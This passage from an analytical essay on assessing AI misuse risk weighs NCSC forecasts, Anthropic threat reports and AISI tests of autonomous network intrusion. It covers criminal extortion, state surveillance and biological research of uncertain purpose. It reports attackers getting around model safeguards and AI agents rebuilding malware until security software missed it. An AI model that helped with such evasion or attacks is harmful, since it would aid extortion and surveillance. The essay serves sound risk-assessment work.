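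Even if Righetti is right about the risk, the sceptics may be right that the next few years will pass without a biological attack. thezvi, who is not sceptical about AI risk in general, expects that nobody will carry out such an attack until well after models have made it possible, because so few people want to and the remaining obstacles are large. Even if the annual chance had already risen to 1.0%, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without such an epidemic. Failed attempts and new laboratory trials would show much sooner whether the skill is still scarce.

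## Criminal groups and cyberattacks

Criminals attack computer networks every day, and investigators have seen some of them use AI. Assessors can therefore check forecasts of cyberattacks against actual attacks, which nobody can yet do for engineered pandemics.

The background harm from cyberattacks is large. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Of these, 337 needed the agency's support, and it rated 80 as nationally significant. The review also cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. A 1% rise in harm would probably be too small to notice in the yearly figures. The £14.7 billion covers attackers of every type and any harm that AI has already added, so it isn't a no-AI baseline for criminals.

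### The forecast of January 2024

In January 2024 the NCSC forecast how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. It sorted them into three types and rated the help each type would get at each stage of an attack. On its scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

| | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
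|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | High | High | Opportunistic |
| Capability | Highly skilled in AI and hacking, well resourced | Skilled in hacking, some limits on resources | Novice skills, few resources |
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malicious software and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
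| Moving through the network after getting in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The four-person extortion gang doesn't fit neatly into either the middle or the right-hand column. It is organised and has high intent, but it can't find new software flaws. The choice of column matters most for making tools, where the NCSC expected organised criminals to gain less than novices.

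The ratings are less precise than the grid makes them look. One cell gives a probability of uplift, while the others give an amount with no probability. In the accompanying text, capable states and most of the companies that sell to them would gain "moderate" uplift in deceiving people and copying data, but the table puts both a notch higher. Readers shouldn't make much of a one-notch difference between cells.

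"From a low base" is a useful warning, but readers can't turn it into a number of victims. Suppose 10,000 novices make one attempt each, and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. That fivefold increase adds 40 victims. If gangs make 1,000 attempts and AI raises their success rate from 5% to 6%, it adds 10. If there were only 1,000 novices, they would add 4 victims, fewer than the gangs. The NCSC's table doesn't include the number of attackers, so readers can't use it to decide which column deserves more attention.

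### How the agency judged without frequencies

The NCSC combined classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. In its published assessment, it reasons mostly from what each stage of an attack requires and which attackers have it, and gives no count of AI-assisted attacks.

Chatbots could already write deceptive messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that would expose them. Anyone could use a chatbot, so every type of attacker would gain, and those who had written the worst messages would gain most. But the NCSC thought an AI could only write malicious software that evades security products if it was trained on good examples of such software. It saw a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states had enough examples. It expected attackers to still need human experts to move through a network.

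This kind of argument is easy to check because its premises are explicit. The agency assumed that the need for good training data would remain the main barrier and that there would be no major breakthrough in AI, the second of which it said to keep under review. It also named a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. That sign is weak on its own, since attacks could also rise for other reasons.

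### The revision of May 2025

By the time the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, its main concern had moved from deceptive messages to software flaws. The agency judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws. The time between a flaw being announced and first being attacked had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Organisations that were slow to install fixes would be more exposed than those that kept up.

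The agency expected skilled criminals to find ways around the safeguards on existing models and sell the resulting tools to novices. A rating for one type of actor can therefore depend on what another type sells, as with brokers who sell access to company networks.

The agency also judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" by 2027, and that skilled people would need to stay involved. On the British yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of 25% to 35%. About three in ten events rated this way should therefore happen, so a single one happening would not prove the forecasters wrong. The agency hedged further by writing that "technical surprise is likely".

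### What criminals did with AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic had seen this way of working in a suspected state campaign in November 2025, and less than a year later it found it in every class of attacker it investigated.

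The main criminal case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the victim to pay. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Another intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

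One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. This case casts doubt on the earlier bound of 40 additional victims a year, which assumes that a shortage of negotiators limits the number of victims. A gang that can demand one payment from a supplier by threatening to leak all its customers' data needs only one negotiation. An assessor should therefore set separate upper bounds on the number of negotiations and the number of organisations harmed. Even if no model ever learns to negotiate, the bound of 40 might hold for negotiations but not for organisations harmed.

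One attacker also claimed to have been paid $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The claim may be false, but it is a reason not to remove people from the "purpose unknown" row just because a company has paid them for reporting a flaw.

Anthropic concludes that an operation's technical sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, criminals working separately and a state operator all sustained campaigns against many victims. The company says such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

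If this is right, assessors will find it harder to divide past attacks among types of actor. In the earlier example of 100 attacks on hospitals, investigators traced 60 to gangs and 20 to others, and couldn't trace the rest. If they traced 10 of the 60 to gangs only because the attackers seemed too clumsy to be a state, the range for gangs would widen from 60–80 to 50–80. Assessors can still sort actors by capacity, because capacity means what the actors could do before using the model.

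Investigators still have other clues to who is behind an attack. A ransom demand is some evidence of motive, although a state can fake one. The ShinyHunters affiliates also made careless mistakes, and one of them exposed their own servers and access credentials. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore stronger for judging an attacker's skill than for identifying a particular attacker.

### A year of banned accounts

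Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable and new, and it says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, for a total of 13,873 observations.

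About two-thirds of the 832 users had sought help with making malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used AI to move through a network they had already entered. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all users. The number of techniques a person used only weakly predicted the score. The most dangerous user, a state espionage campaign, used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users but had connected the model to tools that let it carry out much of the attack itself.

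Technical skill was also a weak guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the score with skill removed, so skill accounts for around 8% of the variation in a simple linear comparison. This supports the view that assessors should test how much a model helps unskilled criminals instead of assuming that they can't use it for serious attacks.

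The score adds points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and actual or potential impact. Anthropic chose to add them because multiplying would give zero whenever one was missing, and it wanted to notice somebody who had built a working weapon but had no known victim. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the total is not a probability or an amount of harm.

The share of users with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They don't think it explains the whole increase, because they also saw a shift towards work inside victims' networks, including by people with low or middling skills.

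### What a provider can't see

A company can ban only people who use its own service and get caught. Guru and colleagues then kept only the banned accounts they could describe in enough detail. Their percentages describe the people behind those accounts, who may differ a great deal from criminals in general.

Suppose 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk criminals use a service all year, and the company catches 20% of each. Its records show 40 low-risk users and 20 higher-risk ones, so the higher-risk share is 33%. Six months later its detectors have improved and catch 50% of the higher-risk group, with no change for the others. The records now show 40 and 50:

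50 ÷ (40 + 50) ≈ 56%

This would produce the published rise even if no criminal changed behaviour. However, detection of risky accounts would have to become 2.5 times as good relative to detection of other accounts. That is a large improvement for half a year, so some of the rise is probably real. A developer could help outsiders judge how much by running its newest detectors on older conversations and publishing both sets of figures.

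The use of Claude for phishing fell in the second half of the study, but criminals may have moved to other models rather than stopped using AI for phishing. A freely available model can write a convincing email, so they may have had no reason to risk using a service that is monitored for abuse. Stolen keys can also make criminal use appear to come from an account holder with no criminal intent. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

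Open models run where their developers cannot monitor them, and they are improving quickly. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. On a simulated 32-step attack, open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. A test of fixed length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model may not get as far in the attack.

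Provider records therefore give a lower bound on misuse. If a company finds 54 people using its model inside victims' networks, the total across all models is at least 54 and could be far higher. A fall in the number of bans might mean that criminals had given up, become better at hiding or downloaded another model.

### The simulated network

On December 1, AISI published a much harder test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its researchers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed the security of the design, and didn't deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

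If the true success rate in these conditions were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. AISI's announcement of the result gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions affect what an assessor can conclude about the extortion gang:

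| Condition | What it means for the gang |
|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. | The gang would do worse with the public version, unless it found a reliable way round them. |
| Nobody was defending the network. | A real security team might notice the attack and stop it. |
| A setup error gave the model extra access at the start. | The result overstates what the model can do from outside, but a gang might buy access from a broker. |
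| AISI ran the test in a simulation. | Real networks vary, and many have weaker security than this one. |

The lack of defenders could matter a great deal. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that the AI attack tools now in use are "noisy" and easy to detect, though future tools may not be. But at $168 a run, a gang can afford many failures. If only one run in 50 worked against real companies, each success would cost $8,400 in computing. That is well below the $50,000 loss at the low end of the earlier ransomware example, and attackers might receive a good part of that loss as a ransom. Because the price of running the model no longer provides much protection, an assessor who wants to show that the risk is low has to rely on safeguards, detection or a shortage of people to collect the money.

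If open models stayed seven months behind, criminals could have an equivalent without working safeguards by mid-2027. AISI warns that its measurements of the gap don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. A developer should still set a review date before mid-2027, because waiting for proof that criminals have such a model would leave no time to prepare.

### Which judgements held

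The NCSC's 2024 forecast covered the two years to January 2026, and much of the evidence comes from after that period. It is fairer to judge the forecast on that period first, and then consider whether it should still be used.

| Judgement in January 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Attacks would almost certainly increase in volume and impact because of AI. | Unproven, because no public count isolates the effect of AI. |
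| Attackers would improve existing methods instead of inventing new ones. | Held, and remained largely true in late 2026. |
| Novices would gain most from help with deceiving people. | Plausible for the first two years, but too narrow a guide to what novices could do by 2026. |
| Capable groups would make AI tools available to anyone who would pay. | Held in effect, although attackers also used free tools made for security testing. |
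| Organised criminals would gain little help with making tools. | Failed by 2026. |
| AI would give novices no help in moving through networks. | Failed, although few of the banned users tried it. |
| Advanced uses would need good data, expertise and resources. | Held at first and failed by 2026, when individuals ran large campaigns with general-purpose models. |

The failures have a common cause in the NCSC's expectation that attackers would need good data to train AI for advanced work. Criminals could instead rent, steal or download general models that others had trained at great expense. The agency partly anticipated this. It noted that attackers already didn't need to build their own models for simple operations because they could use public ones, and it saw a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less over time. But the table's ratings didn't change with those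 conditions, so a reader who copied them into a 2026 assessment would have been badly wrong about criminals.

The judgement about the volume of attacks was the most confident and is the hardest to check. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that the NCSC's 2025 review identified 429 incidents and rated 204 as nationally significant. The figures for the following year were 337 and 80. If the agency counted the same way both times, serious incidents fell by more than half while AI improved rapidly. However, the figures cover only incidents that came to the NCSC's attention, and an attack with AI may replace one that the same gang would have made without it.

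Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of November 3, 2026, experts had seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine attack tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The weaknesses they exploited were not new. This is good evidence that criminals were adopting AI, but the total number of attacks could have risen by less than the number of AI-assisted attacks.

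The May 2025 judgement about full automation now looks too cautious. Before Zero Energy was breached, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. In the criminal cases, people still chose targets and read the stolen data, so the agency was right that people would stay involved, but less right about how skilled they would have to be. Success in a simulation without defenders doesn't prove the forecast about real attacks wrong, but it removes the main reason for thinking them unlikely, which was that the technology couldn't do the work.

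Part of the trouble was the pace of change. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI measures the length of task, in human experts' time, that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a two-year forecast, the difference is large:

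2^(24 ÷ 8) = 8

2^(24 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 34

An analyst who expected an eightfold increase would have prepared for much weaker models than one who expected a 34-fold increase. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more victims, but they suggest that an assessment covering two years needs scheduled reviews every few months.

The NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. The agency's annual review says it is "highly likely", or 80% to 90% on the yardstick, that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. To make the forecast easy to score, the agency would need to specify whether "AI-powered" includes malware that a model only helped write.

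### Replacing the words with quantities

Murray and colleagues' December 2025 cyber-risk models address many of the same questions quantitatively. They start from baselines without AI and link changes in the numbers of attackers and attempts, success rates and damage to an AI model's scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The estimator judges how much an AI model that can solve tasks of a certain difficulty would help with each part of the attack.

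The nine human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Murray and colleagues also asked language models to act as experts. The researchers found that AI generally made attacks faster and more effective, and brought more targets within reach. The main source of the increase in risk differed between scenarios, so the same improvement in a model might bring in more attackers in one scenario and raise the success rate in another.

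This is the biggest improvement on the NCSC's table. Take the earlier case of 50 gangs that attack 40 firms each and succeed 5% of the time, for 100 victims a year. An expert who wrote "uplift" in a cell might mean 10% more gangs, 25% more attempts by each or a success rate 20% higher. If a model did all three, the result would be

55 × 50 × 6% = 165 victims

Three modest changes together add 65%. A table of separate ratings gives no rule for combining them, and a reader could guess a figure closer to 20%. The calculation also shows that the limit on negotiators applies to completed extortions. If the gangs can negotiate with only 140 victims between them, attempts beyond that point add stolen data and disruption but no more completed extortions.

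Estimates from language models deserve the least trust. They are quick and cheap, which helps when nine scenarios contain far more quantities than busy experts can consider. But ten answers from one model share the same training and probably the same mistakes, so if all ten give a 20% rise in success rates, their agreement doesn't show that the figure is accurate. An assessor should first test the models on questions that people have already answered, preferably including some with known outcomes, and widen the ranges if the answers are poor.

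The link to benchmark scores also weakens as models approach perfect scores, as it did in biology. Murray and colleagues' method can use a harder test, but someone would have to ask the experts again.

For now, the numbers are more useful for comparing scenarios and finding what drives the harm than for predicting how many firms criminals will extort next year. Police records could still disprove a prediction of 165 victims if the assessor had specified the country, the firms and the year. The NCSC's "almost certainly" stood for a clear probability, but the agency never said which count of attacks it expected to rise.

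## States and their contractors

Upper bounds on the harm from gangs and small groups depend on what those attackers lack. An extortion gang runs out of negotiators, and an untrained group of three doesn't know how to grow a virus. A government can hire negotiators and virologists, so this reasoning gives no useful upper bound on the harm it could do. An assessor has to consider instead what the government wants and fears, and how much sooner or more cheaply a model would let it act.

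The background harm from states is also far larger. Governments wage wars, imprison dissidents and steal one another's secrets without any help from AI, and much of this is legal under their own laws. A model may give a government few new abilities but let it use its existing ones much faster, more widely and more cheaply.

Suppose that the government with a modest weapons programme has a project that would take its specialists ten years, with six years of reading, design and calculation and four of practical work. If a model makes the desk work ten times as fast, the project takes

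6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 years

A model could help specialists working for a state finish a weapon more than five years sooner, perhaps in time for a war, without giving them any new ability. Testers who check only for new abilities would find no uplift.

Capable states can also train their own models, steal a developer's weights or copy a model's behaviour. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a campaign by people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning and train Alibaba's models on it. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. A government could do the same. If a state would have an equivalent model nine months later anyway, withholding a new one only delays the state by nine months, though that delay may be very valuable.

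Fear of retaliation may keep a state from releasing a contagious weapon, but it does little to stop the same state from reading its citizens' messages, because other governments rarely punish that. The table of actors should therefore record deterrence separately for each harm.

### A chain of unlikely events

In February 2026 Anthropic separately assessed the risk that moderately resourced actors, such as secret weapons programmes or teams with expert help, would use its models to create a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. It had in mind weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Three things would have to happen:

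1. Somebody makes a well-resourced attempt to design such a weapon, in violation of international agreements.
2. The attempt succeeds.
3. The weapon gets out, either deliberately or by accident.

Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". On the British yardstick, that phrase means 10% to 20%, which is presumably far more than Anthropic meant.

The first step is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes. A government with such a programme may not want new weapons, but it has already accepted breaching international agreements. The third step includes accidents, which fear of retaliation does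 not prevent.

Some invented numbers show how the chain works. Suppose there are five such programmes. Over ten years, each has a 10% chance of trying to design a new weapon, a 10% chance of success if it tries, and a 5% chance of releasing the weapon if it succeeds. The combined chance is about

5 × 10% × 10% × 5% = 0.25%

or one in 400. A model that doubled the chance of success would add another 0.25 percentage points. It could also affect the first step, because more governments may attempt something that has become cheaper.

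### Whether the model could help

Anthropic gave its low rating because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not help substantially with this kind of work, though the evidence was mixed. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, the model scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates, and it passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. But when PhD-level experts used it to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would be enough to rule out the ability it was testing for.

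Expert red-teamers found that the model made research faster and broader, but that it also invented citations, was overconfident and couldn't reliably tell a valuable idea from an implausible one. Those faults would be very serious for an amateur. A state programme has specialists who can reject the bad ideas, so it could rely on them for judgement and use the model for speed.

As Zhang reported, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the same model would help moderately resourced state programmes. This is compatible with the judgement that the model couldn't help much only if that judgement is read as a best estimate rather than an upper bound.

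### What "low" and "very low" measure

Anthropic rated new weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" and the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". This order looks backwards, because the company thought Opus 4.6 might already give amateurs significant help with known weapons.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic had classifiers to block help with known weapons but had not extended them to everything a team might need for a new one. It worried that doing so would obstruct valuable medical research. If its judgement about the model's abilities was wrong, there was much less to stop an attacker.

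The difference in severity could also explain the order. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judgement is wrong, in which case the model doubles the chance of success for the five programmes. Suppose too that a new weapon would kill 20 million people. The comparison for known weapons uses the earlier calculation from Righetti's figures, with safeguards that prevent 99% of the increase:

| | Chance the models add each year | Expected deaths they add each year |
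|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | About 1 in 12,000 | 120 |
| New weapons | About 1 in 80,000 | 250 |

Known weapons rank first by probability and new weapons by expected deaths. On these figures, Anthropic's higher rating for new weapons makes sense only if its ratings describe expected harm. But it may also have rated new weapons "low" rather than "very low" because it was less sure about them. Webull reports that by August Anthropic rated both risks as low, with substantial uncertainty about new weapons.

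### From significant help to replacing experts

Between the two reports, Anthropic changed its capability threshold for new weapons. An earlier version, from March 2025, had referred to substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. The latest change took effect on May 26, 2026:

| | February 2026 | From May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | It can "significantly help" threat actors. | It can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. |
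| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Possible damage | Far beyond Covid-19 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

A model crosses the new threshold if such a team could use it to do the whole job, from design to use, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is easier to test than "significantly help", and the stated baseline is an improvement. The new threshold is easier to cross because it requires less damage, but harder because the model must replace an expert.

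According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report acknowledged that its models may significantly help relevant attackers, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one if that help extended to weapons far worse than Covid-19. Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". thezvi thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also objects to developers changing their thresholds as their models approach them, though he accepts that good evidence can sometimes justify a looser rule.

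His first objection is especially strong for states. In the ten-year project, the model saved more than five years without replacing anybody, so it would not have crossed the new threshold. An assessor should separately record how much a model speeds up a programme that already has its experts.

There is also little evidence that models remain below the threshold. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human-run tests for that model's assessment may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if a quarter of specialists would have found the model's help decisive, there would be a 42% chance that none of the three did.

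### A system for 25 million SIM cards

The September report covers harms that governments inflict every day. In one case, a user who was probably an independent consultant in Bamako built a national surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic reports that the user relied on Claude in place of a team of engineers. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can match one person's voice across several SIM cards. Officers can also get an AI-written dossier on any phone number.

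Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the platform, because it runs local models on local computers.

The number of SIM cards overstates the number of victims, since some people own several cards and the intelligence service will never look at most of them. The more serious harm is to the people it does look at. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society. If the service would otherwise have bought a similar platform from a surveillance company two years later, the model added two years of surveillance. If it could never have afforded one, the model may have made the whole system possible.

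Legality is a poor guide to whether such a case belongs in the assessment. Monitoring dissidents may be part of a police officer's job in one country and a crime in another. The entry should name the harm, such as the detention of a journalist, and treat the law as one thing that might prevent it.

### Surveillance at lower cost

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of analysts' time often protects people from intelligence agencies more than secrecy does. The company gave models simulated social media posts and asked them to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. The median case had about 37,000 words, which an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Because the posts were simulated, this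 is only a rough guide to how fast a model would work with real data.

Government offices have made similar savings. According to Anthropic, a single Chinese office that collects intelligence on religious groups now uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once needed many teams of analysts. Suppose an office goes from 500 investigations a month to 3,000, and police detain 1% of the people it investigates. Detentions would rise from 5 a month to 30, or to only 10 if that is the most the police can handle. The rest of the added harm would then be loss of privacy and fear, which are harder to count but still belong in the assessment.

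Withholding one model would not remove most of this uplift. In a separate test, Anthropic asked models to work out from people's posts where they lived. The best model's median error was 20.1 km, and the open model Kimi K3's was 26.4 km. A state that lost access to Claude could switch to Kimi K3 with little loss of accuracy on that task.

AI also makes skilled spies faster. Anthropic describes an operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. When security software detected the attackers' malware, their AI agents rebuilt it until the software stopped detecting it. The attackers already knew how to evade detection, but defenders had been able to slow them down by forcing them to rebuild their tools.

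### Contractors between individual and state

The Malian consultant would be near the bottom of any scale based on numbers of people, yet the platform covers a country. The intelligence service provided the authority and access, the model provided much of the labour, and the consultant brought them together. Several other cases in Anthropic's report are also hard to classify:

| Activity | Who did it | Link to a state |
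|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants among Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China, in Syria | An operator who knew no Arabic | Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) |
| Daily briefings on dissidents and foreign media | A China-based contractor | Worked for government clients (medium confidence) |
| Surveillance software and profiles of Iranians | Two units with 16 accounts | Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) |
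| Intrusions and research into software flaws, with about 50 organisations targeted | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | The company calls it espionage but names no state employer |
| Software for a swarm of attack drones | A small team of Russian freelancers | Not a state entity; the company could not verify their claims of government funding |

The assessor should report the state total as a range, because counting only the high-confidence case would make it too low and counting all five might make it too high.

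Contractors also make it harder to infer from an actor's size how many operations it can run. The operator in the Syrian case used Claude to write messages in the local dialect, translate replies as they came in and check whether the deception was convincing. A state would once have needed an Arabic speaker for this. If one contractor can now do the work of several specialists, the number of operations depends less on how many specialists the state employs and more on how many targets it chooses.

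The same applies to conventional weapons, until someone has to build and test them. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as programmers, researchers and reviewers for guided-weapon software. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work offline.

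In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 5 wrote software that guided a drone into a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of launches, but its success rate across all nine settings was 20%. No model's software reliably hit camouflaged or evasive vehicles. Anthropic expects shortages of materials and manufacturing equipment to remain important obstacles for now. An assessor should therefore count the reduction in software work but not treat the software as a finished weapon.

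### When nobody can establish the purpose

The report also describes five cases of biological research. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | Possible benefit | Cause for concern | What happened with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | The changes could make the virus more harmful, and the work was to take place at a military institute. | Classifiers blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit the research output. |
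| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of dangerous natural strains | The results could help someone create such a strain. | Classifiers confined the researcher to weaker models, which mostly gave clerical help. |
| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Weakened viruses | The same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen that ability. | Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour. |
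| A catalogue of animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the molecules could paralyse people. | The work went largely unblocked. |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly medical | The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in reports to a national programme. | The work went largely unblocked. |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which goes beyond what Anthropic found. WDBO more accurately described research that "could have led to biological weapons".

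Even knowing what each scientist intended might not be enough to classify them correctly. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. In such a programme, the relevant motive is that of whoever directs the work and controls the results. An assessor who sorts users by their own motives would therefore misclassify most of Biopreparat's staff.

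How strongly secrecy suggests a harmful purpose depends on how many harmless users also hide. All five cases involved users who evaded Anthropic's controls, including its ban on use from certain countries. A cancer researcher in one of those countries would also have to hide. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 research groups there work for a weapons programme, and all 10 disguise their location. If 80% of the other 990 also do so, only about 1.2% of the groups that hide work on weapons, hardly more than the 1% among all groups. If only 5% of the others hide, the figure is about 17%. The vague progress reports are somewhat stronger evidence, though scientists may also be vague to protect a discovery from rivals.

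Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Without better evidence of purpose, the number that served a weapons programme could be anything from zero to 35. These efforts belong in the "purpose unknown" row, with a note of who funds the work, who controls the results and whether the researchers intend to publish. The assessor can still judge what the model would add if the purpose turned out to be harmful. In the bird flu case, it would probably have added little, because the researcher was using weaker models.

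### Governments as customers and regulators

Records of banned accounts are a biased sample of the governments that misuse AI. Several users in the September report broke Anthropic's rules by connecting from a country it doesn't serve, and this was sometimes the stated reason for the ban. A government that buys access openly doesn't break that rule. In February Anthropic expected major governments to make substantial use of Opus 4.6. The table of actors should include these customers and the developer's home government, since they also conduct surveillance, espionage and war.

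A developer has reasons to be lenient in those rows, because a government may be its customer and also have the power to regulate it. It also has investors to consider. WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September report. These interests are a good reason to have outsiders check its findings, though they don't make the findings false. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of its risk reports. According to The Next Web, the trust did not request one for the August report.

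Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Its policy also suggests that states under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. Someone would still have to decide which regimes are credible, and every government has an interest in that decision.

Governments know things about weapons programmes that AI developers don't, but they tend to publish more about their rivals' programmes than about their own. Developers can now see weapons work at the design stage, which investigators used to piece together from recovered hardware and public sources. A reviewer with access to both kinds of evidence could assess the risk better than either a developer or a government alone.

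The reviewer who assesses the developer's home government should come from another country or an international body. Few governments would show such a reviewer their secret programmes, so the home government's entry will probably have one of the widest ranges in the table.

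## Deciding on safeguards and revising the assessment

After assessing every type of actor, the company has to decide whether the total risk is acceptable. It should set the limit before it sees the results, or someone may pick one just above the estimated risk. Testing can't determine the limit, because setting it requires a judgement about how much danger a company may impose on other people in return for a model's benefits.

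Suppose the company will accept an added chance of catastrophe of 0.1% a year, and it has these upper bounds on the risk its model adds:

| Actor type | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and small groups | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| Criminal groups | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| States and their contractors | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Total | 0.41% | 0.09% |

The company can release the model with its safeguards. Even a perfect defence against small groups would lower the total from 0.09% to 0.06%, so any further effort should probably go into defending against states. Without safeguards the bound is too high, although the true risk might still be below 0.1%. In that case the company could look for better evidence, add protections, offer the model to fewer people or wait.

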